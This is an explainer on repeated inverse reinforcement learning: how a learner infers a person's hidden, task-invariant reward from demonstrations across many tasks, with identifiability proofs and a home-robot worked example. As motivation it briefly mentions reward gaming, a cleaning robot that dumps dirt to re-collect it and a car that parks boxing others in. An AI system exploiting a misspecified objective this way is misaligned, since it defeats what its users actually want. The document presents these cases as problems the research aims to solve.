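# Repeated inverse reinforcement learning: learning one hidden reward from behavior across many tasks

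## The problem of one hidden reward behind many tasks

Repeated inverse reinforcement learning is a machine learning problem in which a learner watches a person act in a series of tasks and tries to work out what the person values. The learner knows the part of those values that changes from task to task, but the part that stays the same is hidden. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) named the problem and proved the first results about it in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning for AI Safety*. They wanted a learner that could act for a person in new tasks and rarely surprise that person unpleasantly.

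"Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning" uses a working day as an example. A person gets coffee, drives to work and deals with co-workers. Each task has its own goal, but the person brings the same concerns about health, money, and moral and legal rules to all of them. A learner that inferred those concerns could predict how the person would want a new task done.

### States, policies and occupancy

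The usual mathematical model of a task is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a starting distribution over the states, transition rules, a reward for each state and a discount factor. The transition rules give the probability of each next state based only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1, and each further step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. A small γ puts nearly all the weight on immediate reward, while any γ below 1 keeps the sum of bounded rewards finite even if the task never ends (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026).

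One reviewer for NIPS (2017), the conference that published the paper, found examples like the working day too broad to show how the algorithms would work in practice. A home robot makes a smaller one. The robot moves between a dock, a hallway, a nursery and a garden. Its owner likes having it in some of these places more than in others:

| Place | Intrinsic reward θ* |
|---|---|
| Dock (reference) | 0 |
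| Hallway | 0.30 |
| Nursery | −0.60 |
| Garden | 0.85 |

Adding the same amount to all four numbers would not change any decision, so we can fix the dock's number at 0. The robot does not know the other three, so the number of unknown reward parameters, d, is 3.

Suppose the dock opens onto the hallway, and the hallway onto the nursery and the garden. At each step the robot moves to an adjoining place or stays where it is. It starts at the dock, and γ is 0.9. Under the policy "go to the garden and stay there" it spends the first step in the hallway and every later step in the garden. State occupancy is the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each state:

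η(s) = (1 − γ) · E[ 1(s₁ = s) + γ · 1(s₂ = s) + γ² · 1(s₃ = s) + … ]

The states after the first, second and later moves are s₁, s₂ and so on. The function 1(·) equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over random outcomes. The factor (1 − γ) makes the shares add up to 1. Under the garden policy, the hallway's share is 0.1 and the garden's is 0.9.

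The value of a policy is the discounted reward it collects on average, scaled by the same factor. Grouping that sum by state gives the formula on which nearly all the later results rest:

value = reward · η = Σ reward(s) × η(s)

Settling in the garden has a value of 0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.795 under the owner's intrinsic reward, compared with 0.30 for the hallway and −0.51 for the nursery. The occupancies depend on the environment and the policy, not on what the owner wants. An environment therefore determines which occupancy vectors are possible, and an optimal policy is one whose vector has the largest dot product with the reward.

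### Why one task cannot settle the reward

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for a good policy. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a policy, assumes it is optimal, and looks for the reward. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) proposed using it to learn a skill from an expert or to find out what a natural system optimizes. They also identified the main obstacle, degeneracy, which means that a large set of rewards makes the same observed policy optimal. This set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, since that makes every policy optimal. Newer methods still face this problem, and *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) describes inverse reinforcement learning as ill-posed because of it.

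If a person chooses a policy with occupancy η*, the learner can conclude that reward · η* is at least as large as reward · η for the occupancy η of every other available policy. Each comparison is a linear inequality. The rewards that satisfy all of these inequalities form the consistent set, which seldom contains only one reward.

When the owner has no special errand and steers the robot to the garden, the robot learns that the garden is worth at least as much as any other place. It learns very little about the nursery, because the owner would steer the same way if the nursery were worth 0.60 instead of −0.60.

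Ng and Russell dealt with this by using a rule of thumb that picks the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. Such rules have worked well for copying a demonstrated skill, but they guarantee nothing about a new task. If the robot has inferred a reward of 0.60 for the nursery and the garden door is locked one day, it will go to the nursery and stay there. Under the owner's reward, it then gets −0.51, when it could have got 0.30 in the hallway.

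### The task as an environment and a known reward

Amin and colleagues split the person's reward into an intrinsic reward θ*, which is the same in every task, and a task reward R_t, which expresses the goal of task t. The person acts optimally for the sum θ* + R_t. Each task is a pair (E_t, R_t), where the environment E_t consists of the states, actions, starting distribution, transition rules and discount factor. All tasks share states, actions and a discount factor, but the starting distribution, transition rules and task reward may differ.

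The learner knows all of this except θ*. It has a set of candidates that contains θ*, and it knows that no entry of θ* exceeds 1 in absolute value. The person cannot tell the learner what θ* is. Amin and colleagues assume only that the person can judge a policy and demonstrate an optimal one. They require a demonstration to give only the state occupancy, not the whole policy, because a person can hardly show what to do in states that the task never reaches.

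"Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning" splits the reward into a stated part for each task and a hidden part shared by all tasks, in order to address misspecified rewards. Writing a goal down in full detail is tedious and takes a lot of work, but a short, high-level goal can allow behavior that nobody wanted. In a standard example, a cleaning robot that earns reward for each bit of dirt it picks up dumps the dirt out and picks it up again. Similarly, a self-driving car may park in a free space and box other cars in. The car has met the goal its designers wrote down, R_t, but has violated a preference that its owner holds in every task and never spelled out. The model represents such preferences with θ*.

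The home robot can make the same kind of error. Suppose the garden door is locked and the errand is cleaning, with a task reward of 0.5 in the nursery, 0.2 in the hallway and 0 at the dock. A robot that maximizes only the task reward goes to the nursery and stays there. Under the owner's full reward, the nursery is worth 0.5 − 0.60 = −0.10 and the hallway 0.2 + 0.30 = 0.50, so the nursery policy has a value of 0.1 × 0.50 + 0.9 × (−0.10) = −0.04. Staying in the hallway has a value of 0.50, so the robot loses 0.54 by maximizing only the task reward.

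If the owner now demonstrates the hallway policy, the robot can infer that the hallway total is at least the nursery total, so the hallway's intrinsic reward exceeds the nursery's by at least 0.3. The hallway total must also be at least 0, the total at the dock, so the hallway's intrinsic reward is at least −0.2. This rules out the robot's earlier guess of 0.60 for the nursery if the hallway is worth 0.30. It also rules out the all-zero reward, because an owner with no intrinsic preferences would have cleaned the nursery. The robot remains as uncertain about the garden as before, because nobody could reach it.

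### Who picks the tasks

What a learner can infer about the hidden reward depends on which tasks are used, and Amin and colleagues study two protocols that differ in who chooses them.

| | The learner picks | "Nature" picks |
|---|---|---|
| Source of (E_t, R_t) | The learner, free to set any task | Circumstances, or an adversary |
| What the learner does | Watches the person act | Proposes a policy |
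| When the person demonstrates | In every task | Only after a mistake |
| What should stay small | The number of tasks needed to find θ* within a stated error | The number of mistakes |

In this kind of theory, "Nature" usually means whatever lies outside the learner's control. Amin and colleagues allow Nature to choose tasks adversarially, so a guarantee proved in this setting holds for every possible sequence of tasks, even if future tasks don't resemble past ones.

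A round of this second protocol runs as follows. The learner sees E_t and R_t and proposes a policy with occupancy η_t. The person compares it with an optimal policy, whose occupancy is η*_t, and works out the loss:

loss = (θ* + R_t) · (η*_t − η_t)

If the loss is at most ε, a tolerance fixed in advance, the person gives no demonstration. A larger loss counts as a mistake, and the person then reveals η*_t. With ε at 0.1, the robot that proposes to clean the nursery makes a mistake and gets to see the hallway policy. If it had proposed the hallway, it would have seen no demonstration.

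Both protocols are demanding for the person, but in different ways. When the learner picks the tasks, the person has to act in surroundings arranged for the learner's benefit, which may be nothing like ordinary life. When nature picks them, the person goes about ordinary business but has to judge every proposal by its average result over all possible chance outcomes.

### Finding the reward and acting well

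The two protocols also have different aims. Identification means finding θ* within a stated error, ignoring differences that could never affect behavior, such as a constant added to every state's reward. Acting well means keeping the loss small in the tasks that arrive.

Identification is the stronger of the two. Suppose the learner knows every entry of θ* to within ε/2. Occupancies add up to 1, so replacing the true reward with the estimate changes the value of any policy by at most ε/2. In any task, the policy that is best under the estimate is therefore at most ε worse than the truly best one, so the learner never makes another mistake.

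The reverse does not hold. Amin and colleagues give a simple example in which the same environment repeats forever with a task reward of zero. After one demonstration, the learner can copy what it saw and never err again, but it will never find out which of the many consistent rewards is the true one. Similarly, if the garden door always stays locked, the home robot can serve its owner perfectly without learning the 0.85. Its ignorance can do harm only if the door opens, and the resulting mistake then brings a demonstration that reduces that ignorance.

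This is why the results for the two protocols differ so much. A learner that chooses its own tasks can find θ* by a kind of binary search. When nature chooses the tasks, there is a limit on the total number of mistakes the learner makes, but no guarantee that it will ever learn the reward.

### Where the problem came from

The idea began a year earlier, in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016). There the learner is an experimenter who picks environments, and the task has no reward of its own. For example, a psychologist can rebuild a maze to learn what motivates a mouse, and someone studying a driver can ask for a drive over different terrain. Amin and Singh also mention a marketer who watches visitors to a website to learn how much they value various offers.

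In one of Amin and Singh's examples, an agent in a walled grid always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, has a smaller reward and the agent passes through it when doing so adds no steps. The agent's behavior in this layout fits both explanations, but moving the walls can distinguish them. In a layout where x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, the agent goes to y, which shows that y is rewarding and puts a bound on its reward relative to x's. Amin and Singh consider both an experimenter who can impose any transition rules and, more realistically, one who has a limited set of environments.

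The 2017 paper, which NIPS published under the shorter title *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, added the task reward. This lets a learner vary the stated goal without changing the surroundings, which is often far easier than rebuilding a maze. The paper also introduced the protocol in which nature picks the tasks and the learner has to act as well as watch.

Most earlier work on inverse reinforcement learning used data from a single fixed environment. Some used several, but the researchers did not choose the environments and aimed to reproduce good behavior in them. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a 2016 framework in which a person and a machine act together, lets the person help reduce the machine's uncertainty. It also considers only one environment, and Amin and colleagues point out that the reward remains ambiguous there.

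Behavior cloning, the simplest form of imitation, doesn't use a reward. Gammelli and colleagues describe it as learning a policy directly from expert demonstrations. This works as long as the environment stays the same, but a robot that has cloned "stay in the hallway" will keep doing so even after someone unlocks the garden door. If the learner recovers the reward instead, it can compute a new policy when conditions change. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) also gives this as a benefit of recovering the reward. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, called the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

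*Meta Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Maximum Reward Sharing for Human Motion Analysis* (2017), like the work of Amin and colleagues, gives the demonstrator an inherent reward that underlies every task. In the 2017 model, the reward for each task is a random variation on the inherent one, and the learner has to estimate both from behavior. Amin and colleagues instead give the learner R_t exactly, so it can subtract the known part from every comparison, and each demonstration then gives information about θ* alone.

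## Which rewards behavior can and cannot tell apart

When a person demonstrates a policy, the learner can work out exactly which rewards would make that policy optimal. Demonstrations on more tasks shrink this set. But some differences between rewards never affect behavior, so the set does not shrink to a single reward even if the learner sees every possible task.

### One environment

Suppose first that there is no task reward. Ng and Russell gave an exact test of whether a reward θ makes a policy π optimal. Let P_a be the matrix of transition probabilities under action a, P_π the matrix under the policy, and I the identity matrix. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every action a and in every state,

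(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ θ ≥ 0

The vector (I − γP_π)⁻¹ θ gives the expected discounted reward from arriving in each state and then following π. Multiplying it by P_a gives the expected reward from taking action a once and then returning to π. The condition therefore means that departing from π for one step never increases the expected reward, which implies that longer departures don't either.

Suppose the home robot's owner demonstrates this policy: move from the dock or the nursery to the hallway, move from the hallway to the garden, and stay in the garden. Write h, n and g for the rewards of the hallway, nursery and garden, with the dock at 0 and γ at 0.9. The test gives several inequalities, but they all follow from three:

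- g ≥ h
- 0.1h + 0.9g ≥ 0
- n ≤ 0.1h + 0.9g

Each inequality cuts off part of the space of rewards along a plane. Since every reward also lies between −1 and 1, the remaining rewards form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. It fills about 27% of the cube of candidate rewards and contains the owner's true reward, but also the robot's earlier wrong guess, in which n = 0.60.

A constant reward, including the all-zero reward, is consistent with every policy in every environment. If every state has the same reward c, every entry of (I − γP_π)⁻¹ θ is c/(1 − γ). The rows of P_π and P_a each sum to 1, so both matrices leave this vector unchanged. Their difference P_π − P_a therefore maps it to 0, which passes the test.

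In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) studied several kinds of data, including demonstrations and comparisons between trajectories. They found that many rewards can fit even unlimited data equally well, so watching the same behavior for longer would not tell those rewards apart.

### A second environment

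Amin and Singh shrink the set of consistent rewards by changing the environment. A reward then has to pass the test in every environment, so the new set is the overlap of the sets from each environment. If someone locks the garden and the owner keeps the robot in the hallway, the robot learns that h ≥ 0 and n ≤ h. This rules out the reward with h = 0.30 and n = 0.60 and leaves about 8% of the cube. However, n could still be anything from −1 to h.

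The walled grid works the same way. In the first layout, the agent walks through y on its way to x without stopping, so y's reward is at most x's. In the layout where the agent prefers y, x is seven steps farther away than y. If the agent stays at y and all other squares have zero reward, y's reward must be at least γ⁷ times x's. With γ = 0.8, the value Amin and Singh use in their maze experiments, the two layouts together put y's reward between 0.21 and 1 times x's, though neither gives both limits alone.

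### Missing evidence and choice of units

Amin and Singh call uncertainty about the reward experimental when two rewards would lead to different behavior in some task, but the tasks so far have not revealed the difference. A suitable new task can remove this uncertainty.

Amin and Singh call the other kind of ambiguity representational. A person with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states behaves exactly like a person with rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because the second list is the first with 1 subtracted and the result divided by 3. They compare this to counting in dollars or cents. No experiment can remove this ambiguity, but it doesn't affect behavior, so they fix the units by giving the worst state 0 and the best state 1. In these units, the home robot's owner values the nursery at 0, the dock at 0.41, the hallway at 0.62 and the garden at 1.

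Constant rewards need separate treatment. The all-zero reward stays in the consistent set after any number of experiments, so the learner can never rule it out. The learner can't confirm it either, because a person who is indifferent to everything may do anything, including exactly what the home robot's owner does in every environment. An algorithm guaranteed to recognize indifference would therefore give the wrong answer for the owner. For this reason, Amin and Singh say that an algorithm identifies rewards if its answer is behaviorally equivalent to the true reward whenever the true reward is not constant, and they allow any answer when it is constant.

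### Scale and constant: the 2016 result

Amin and Singh proved that if the learner can consider every possible environment, two rewards are behaviorally equivalent exactly when they become identical after rescaling to the range from 0 to 1. Without task rewards, behavior can therefore determine θ* up to a positive scale and an added constant.

One direction of the proof follows from Ng and Russell's inequality. Multiplying θ by a positive number does not change the sign of the left side, and adding the same constant to every state's reward does not change the left side at all.

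For the other direction, take two rewards that still differ after rescaling. If they disagree about which states are worst or best, an environment with two actions, each leading to a different state, can distinguish them. Suppose state i is worst under the first reward but not under the second, and state j is worst under the second. Under the second reward, going to i is the only optimal choice. Under the first, going to j is optimal because j is at least as good as i, so the sets of optimal policies differ.

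If the two rewards match on the best and worst states, they must differ on some state in between, and a gamble reveals the difference. Suppose the robot's owner values the hallway at 0.62 and a second person values it at 0.50, while both value the nursery at 0 and the garden at 1. In one environment, each chooses between the hallway for certain and a gamble with a 55% chance of the garden and a 45% chance of the nursery. The gamble is worth 0.55 to both, so the owner takes the hallway and the second person gambles.

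### Known task rewards fix the scale

In the 2017 model, the known task reward R_t removes the ambiguity about the scale of the intrinsic reward. Amin and colleagues proved that two intrinsic rewards θ and θ′ are behaviorally equivalent across all tasks if and only if they differ by the same constant in every state.

Adding a constant c to every state's reward does not change the ranking of policies. State occupancies add up to 1, so the value of every policy rises by exactly c.

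If θ − θ′ is not constant, it is lower in some state i than in some other state j. Let the task reward be R = −θ′. A person with intrinsic reward θ′ then has a total reward of 0 in every state, so every policy is optimal. A person with intrinsic reward θ has a total reward of θ − θ′. In an environment where the person can either stay in i or move to j for good, staying in i is optimal for θ′ but not for θ, so the two rewards are not equivalent.

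This proof compares whole sets of optimal policies, but a learner sees only one policy, and the indifferent person might pick the same one as the other person. A slightly different task reward avoids this problem by making the two people prefer opposite things. For example, suppose the robot's owner values the hallway at 0.30 and the dock at 0, and another person's intrinsic rewards are all half as large. Without an errand, the two behave identically in every environment. With a known task reward of −0.20 in the hallway, the owner's total there is 0.10, so the robot should go to the hallway. The other person's total there is −0.05, so the robot should stay at the dock.

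The known reward R_t lets the learner determine the scale of θ*. Multiplying both by the same number would leave behavior unchanged, but the learner knows R_t and so cannot rescale it. The point at which the person switches from one policy to another shows the difference in intrinsic reward between the two policies, in units of R_t. The exception for constant rewards is also unnecessary, since an indifferent owner would follow the errand and keep the robot at the dock.

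### A person who sometimes chooses the worse action

A perfect optimizer's choice shows only which option is better. A softmax demonstrator chooses better actions more often but not always, and how often it chooses them also shows how much better they are. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) worked out what such a demonstrator's behavior reveals.

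In their model, the person maximizes reward plus λ times the entropy of the choices, a measure of how evenly the person spreads them over the actions. A λ near 0 gives a near-perfect optimizer, and a large λ gives nearly random choices. The reward θ(s, a) can depend on the action as well as the state. Let v(s) be the total that the person expects from state s onward, including the entropy term, and Q(s, a) the total from starting with action a. The probability of each action is then

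π(a|s) = exp( (Q(s, a) − v(s)) / λ ), where Q(s, a) = θ(s, a) + γ Σ P_a(s, s′) v(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

θ(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P_a(s, s′) v(s′)

The learner can observe π, but not v. Cao and colleagues proved that any choice of v gives a reward θ for which π is optimal. If we choose any v and compute θ from the formula, then adding up exp(Q(s, a)/λ) over the actions gives exp(v(s)/λ), because the probabilities add up to 1. This is the equation that defines the optimal value, and it has only one solution when γ is below 1. So v is the optimal value function for this θ, and the observed policy is optimal.

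One environment therefore leaves one free number per state. Counting gives the same answer. With 10 states and 5 actions, there are 50 unknown rewards. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy provides only 40 independent numbers, which leaves 10 free. This ambiguity arises because an action can be attractive for its immediate reward or for the later rewards it leads to, and the choice probabilities depend only on the sum of the two.

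Economists knew of this limit earlier. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) attributes the result to Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and to Cao and colleagues. Machine learning researchers usually call the part of the reward that behavior leaves undetermined potential shaping, a shift of reward between the present and the future that cancels out along every path.

### Why two environments can be enough

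The shift cancels out only under the transition rules and discount factor for which it was computed. If the same person acts in a second environment, the formula gives a second expression for the same reward, with a new unknown function v₂. Setting the two expressions equal gives, for every state and action,

[v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ P¹_a(s, s′) v₁(s′)] − [v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ P²_a(s, s′) v₂(s′)] = λ log π₂(a|s) − λ log π₁(a|s)

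The learner knows the right side. The left side is linear in two unknowns per state, v₁ and v₂. One degree of freedom always remains, because adding a constant c to the reward raises v₁ by c/(1 − γ₁) and v₂ by c/(1 − γ₂) and changes neither policy. If this is the only freedom left, the learner can solve for v₁ and then compute the reward, each up to a constant.

Cao and colleagues stated this requirement as a property of functions on the states, which is hard to check. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turned it into a calculation. The coefficients of the equations form a matrix with one row for each state-action pair and two columns for each state. With |S| states, the learner can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank of this matrix (its number of independent columns)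 is 2|S| − 1. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random problems with 18 states and 5 actions, and the rank was always 35, as the condition requires.

Two discount factors can also be enough, even if the transition rules are the same, because changing the discount factor changes the weight of future rewards but not of immediate ones. Cao and colleagues tested this on a random problem with 10 states and 5 actions. Given only the policy for γ = 0.95, their method reproduced the policy almost perfectly but found the wrong reward. When they added the policy for γ = 0.25, it recovered the reward up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors.

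### A case with two places

A smaller version of the home has only the dock and the hallway, with two actions that always work, "head for the hallway" and "head for the dock". The owner's true reward is 0.30 for each step that the robot begins in the hallway, whichever action it takes. With λ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the owner heads for the hallway with probability 0.937 from either place.

The learner does not know whether the owner likes being in the hallway or likes heading there. Let k be the extra reward for starting a step in the hallway instead of the dock, and b the extra reward for choosing to head for the hallway. This choice adds b now and k one step later. After that, both places offer the same options, so λ times the log odds of the choice equals b + γk. The observed probability gives b + 0.9k = 0.27.

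The true reward, with k = 0.30 and b = 0, fits this equation, but so does k = 0 with b = 0.27. The owner may be getting 0.30 in the next step or 0.27 immediately, which are worth the same at this discount factor.

Suppose the wheels now slip, so that the robot ends up in the wrong place a quarter of the time. Choosing the hallway then raises the chance of being there from 25% to 75%, which halves the weight on k. A change in the discount factor also changes this weight:

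| Setting | Probability of heading for the hallway | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| Actions always work, γ = 0.9 | 0.937 | b + 0.90k = 0.270 |
| Wheels slip, γ = 0.9 | 0.794 | b + 0.45k = 0.135 |
| Actions always work, γ = 0.5 | 0.818 | b + 0.50k = 0.150 |

Any two of these equations give k = 0.30 and b = 0. An owner who only liked choosing the hallway would have chosen it with probability 0.937 in all three settings.

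A new errand in the same environment would not have separated present from future reward. If a known task reward adds 0.10 for each step that begins in the hallway, the equation becomes b + 0.9(k + 0.10) = 0.36, which is the old equation with 0.09 added to both sides. In general, potential shaping depends only on the environment, so the ambiguity it creates remains however the task reward changes. Known task rewards determine the hidden reward's scale for a perfect optimizer, but separating present from future reward requires a change in the environment, a change in the discount factor or an assumption about the form of the reward.

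The simplest such assumption, which Amin and colleagues make, is that the reward depends only on the state. In this example, it means b = 0, and the first equation alone gives k = 0.30. Cao and colleagues show that one environment is enough to determine a state-only reward if the actions differ sufficiently in where they lead. Rolland and colleagues point out that under the same condition, two discount factors are enough to determine a reward that also depends on actions.

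Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same limits geometrically, as a basis for choosing environments. Each environment has an identifiable subspace, the set of directions in which a change in the reward changes the person's behavior. When the actions always work in the two-place home, raising k by 1 and lowering b by 0.9 doesn't change behavior, so no number of demonstrations can measure that direction. Demonstrations can measure it when the wheels slip, because the change in reward then affects behavior.

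Some differences between rewards do not affect behavior in any environment. Rolland and colleagues proved that no number of demonstrators is enough to identify the reward if part of the state, such as the weather, evolves independently of everything the person does. A reward that depends only on the weather never affects a choice. But the learner may not need to know that part of the reward to act well. In a simulated grid with wind, Rolland and colleagues could not recover the reward from behavior under four wind patterns, yet the reward they obtained gave the right policy under a new pattern.

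### What the results require of the data

All of these results assume that the learner knows the environments exactly and that the same intrinsic reward applies in each. They differ in what else the learner has to know or see:

| Result | What the learner sees | What else it must know | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amin and Singh | Optimal policies in any environment | Nothing further | Positive scale and added constant |
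| Amin and colleagues | Optimal state occupancies in any task | Task rewards | Added constant |
| Cao and colleagues, one environment | Exact action probabilities in every state | λ | One number per state |
| Cao and colleagues; Rolland and colleagues, two environments | Exact action probabilities in every state of both | λ | Added constant, if the rank condition holds |

For a softmax demonstrator, λ sets the scale of the reward, as R_t does for a perfect optimizer. Doubling both θ* and λ leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a learner cannot recover the reward's scale unless it is given λ. Treating λ as known is a strong assumption, because nobody can measure a person's λ directly. Rolland and colleagues also concede that real people do not follow the idealized model, though they extend their results from entropy to a broader class of penalties. Their tests, like those of Cao and colleagues,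 use simulated demonstrators.

The learner could only get exact probabilities from an endless record of behavior in which every state and action keeps recurring. With a finite record, its estimates contain errors, which matter more when the two environments are similar. Suppose the wheels slip only 1% of the time. The second equation is then b + 0.882k = 0.2646, and the rank condition still holds. But if the learner estimates the first probability as 0.931 instead of 0.937, it concludes that k is −0.24, which would mean the owner dislikes the hallway. When the wheels slip a quarter of the time, the same error only moves the estimate of k from 0.30 to 0.28.

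*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) constructs a similar failure with two states, one of which is rewarding. Actions have no effect on where the person goes in the first environment and only a slight effect in the second. The rank condition holds, but a reward with the opposite sign explains the behavior in both environments almost perfectly. In a third environment, where actions matter, a policy based on that reward does badly.

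Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no rank condition with a measure of how different the environments are. Each environment has a set of reward changes that don't affect behavior in it. They measure the angles between two such sets, leaving out constant changes, which both sets always contain. If the smallest of these angles is large enough given the accuracy of the data, a reward that nearly explains the behavior in both environments also gives a nearly optimal policy under any other transition rules.

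## Finding the reward when the learner can set any task

A learner that can set its own tasks can arrange each one so that the person's choice rules out half of the remaining possibilities, instead of relying on being given two environments that differ enough. Amin and colleagues proved that such a learner can find every entry of θ* to within ε after O(log(1/ε)) demonstrations. O(·) means "at most a constant multiple of", so halving ε adds only a fixed number of demonstrations.

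### Stay, or go to the reference state

The learner uses the same environment in every task and changes only the task reward. One state is the reference state, where the intrinsic reward and the task reward are both 0. Every other state has one action that stays there and one that goes to the reference state, and no action leaves the reference state. Each task starts in one of the other states, chosen uniformly at random.

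In the home, the dock is the reference. The robot starts in the hallway, the nursery or the garden, each with probability 1/3, and the owner either keeps it there for good or sends it straight to the dock for good. Keeping it in place s earns θ*(s) + R_t(s) at every step, while the dock earns 0. The owner's choice therefore gives the learner one of two inequalities:

- if the robot stays, θ*(s) ≥ −R_t(s)
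- if the robot goes to the dock, θ*(s) ≤ −R_t(s)

The discount factor doesn't affect this choice, because the better option is better at every step. If the total is 0, both actions are optimal and both inequalities are true, so the learner draws a correct conclusion whichever action is chosen.

State occupancy is enough to show what the owner chose. No other state leads to s, so the occupancy of s is 1/d if the robot stays there and 0 if it leaves at once.

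Before the first task, the learner knows only that θ*(s) lies between −1 and 1. It sets R_t(s) to minus the midpoint of this interval, observes the choice and keeps the half of the interval consistent with it. The garden's first task reward is 0, and the owner keeps the robot there, so the garden's intrinsic reward is at least 0. Task rewards of −0.5 and then −0.75 lower the garden's total reward to 0.35 and 0.10, and the robot stays both times. At −0.875 the total is −0.025, and the owner sends the robot to the dock. The garden's intrinsic reward must then lie between 0.75 and 0.875, so the learner tries −0.8125 next.

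The learner runs the same search for all three places at once. Each cell below gives the task reward, rounded to four decimals, and the owner's choice:

| Task | Hallway (θ* = 0.30) | Nursery (θ* = −0.60) | Garden (θ* = 0.85) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, stay | 0, dock | 0, stay |
| 2 | −0.5, dock | 0.5, dock | −0.5, stay |
| 3 | −0.25, stay | 0.75, stay | −0.75, stay |
| 4 | −0.375, dock | 0.625, stay | −0.875, dock |
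| 5 | −0.3125, dock | 0.5625, dock | −0.8125, stay |
| 6 | −0.2813, stay | 0.5938, dock | −0.8438, stay |
| 7 | −0.2969, stay | 0.6094, stay | −0.8594, dock |
| Remaining interval | 0.2969 to 0.3125 | −0.6094 to −0.5938 | 0.8438 to 0.8594 |
| Midpoint | 0.3047 | −0.6016 | 0.8516 |

### Why seven tasks are enough

Each interval starts with length 2, and every task halves it. After k tasks, its midpoint is at most 2^−k from the true reward. The learner can stop once 2^−k ≤ ε, which takes log₂(1/ε) tasks, rounded up. For ε = 0.01, log₂ 100 is about 6.64, so 7 tasks are enough. A tolerance of 0.001 takes 10 tasks, and 0.000001 takes 20.

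The robot can now plan with the midpoints. They are 0.0047 too high for the hallway and 0.0016 too low for the nursery, and the other errors lie between these two. The robot's plan is therefore at most 0.0063 worse for the owner than the best plan, whatever the next environment and task reward.

The number of tasks needed doesn't depend on the number of states because each demonstration answers a separate yes-or-no question for every state. A home with a thousand places would also take seven tasks. If each task offered a choice in only one place, the three searches would take 21 tasks. An adversary can set tasks this way, which is why the number of states matters when nature picks the tasks.

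With two actions per state, no other method could do much better. There are d + 1 states, so there are at most 2^(d+1) possible demonstrations, and each provides at most d + 1 bits. Locating d numbers to within ε takes d · log₂(1/ε) bits, so the learner needs at least five tasks for the home when ε = 0.01.

However, the learner reduces the number of tasks without reducing the behavior it needs to see in each one, because the owner has to show what to do from every starting place. If the owner can show only single runs, each run starts in one place and settles one question, so the owner has to give 21 runs for this home. With 100 places besides the dock, the owner would have to give 700. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the 2017 model gives the learner full information about the person's policy. In their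 own model, the learner sees one trajectory in each environment it selects.

### Gambles in place of task rewards

Amin and Singh's 2016 algorithm works without task rewards, so the learner has no known amount to compare with a state's reward. Instead, the learner first finds the person's best and worst states, then measures other states against them.

The learner finds the best and worst states with knockout tournaments. To find the best, it pairs off the states and sets up an environment in which the person can stay in a state or move to its partner. Staying shows that the state is worth at least as much as its partner. One environment tests all pairs at once, so each round eliminates half of the candidates, and about log₂(d + 1) rounds leave only the best state. A similar tournament finds the worst.

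In the home, the first environment pairs the dock with the hallway and the nursery with the garden. The hallway and the garden win. The second environment pairs these two winners, and the garden is best. It also pairs the two losers, the dock and the nursery, because the worst place must have lost in the first round. The nursery is worst. Two environments are therefore enough for both tournaments.

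The learner then sets tasks in which no action takes the robot out of the garden or the nursery. In the dock and the hallway, the owner can either keep the robot where it is or take a gamble that sends it to the garden with probability p and to the nursery otherwise. On a scale where the nursery is worth 0 and the garden 1, this gamble is worth p. The hallway is worth 0.62, so the owner keeps the robot there when p is 0.5 and gambles when p is 0.75. The learner halves the interval as before, with a separate p for each place. After six gambles in each place, it has narrowed the hallway's value to between 0.609 and 0.625 and the dock's to between 0.406 and 0.422.

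The tournaments take O(log d) environments and the gambles take O(log(1/ε)), for a total of O(log(d/ε)). With a thousand states and ε = 0.01, the tournaments take ten environments, if they share environments as in the home example, and the gambles take six. With task rewards, seven tasks would be enough. Amin and colleagues describe the proof without task rewards as only slightly more complex than their own.

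The tolerance means different things in the two results. In the 2016 algorithm, an error of 0.01 is 1% of the gap between the person's worst and best states, or 0.0145 in units of the task reward for the robot's owner. The learner never finds out how large that gap is, because choices made without task rewards do not determine the scale of θ*.

### The standard gamble

The gamble between best and worst is much older than inverse reinforcement learning. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used it in the 1940s to measure preferences, and decision analysts call it the standard gamble. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, describe a typical medical version. A patient imagines having a condition that limits daily activities, and a pill that cures it with probability p but otherwise causes a painless death. The interviewer varies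 p until the patient changes their answer about whether to take the pill. That p is the value of living with the condition, on a scale from 0 to 1. Interviewers can use binary search to choose each p, but they more often lower it in small steps.

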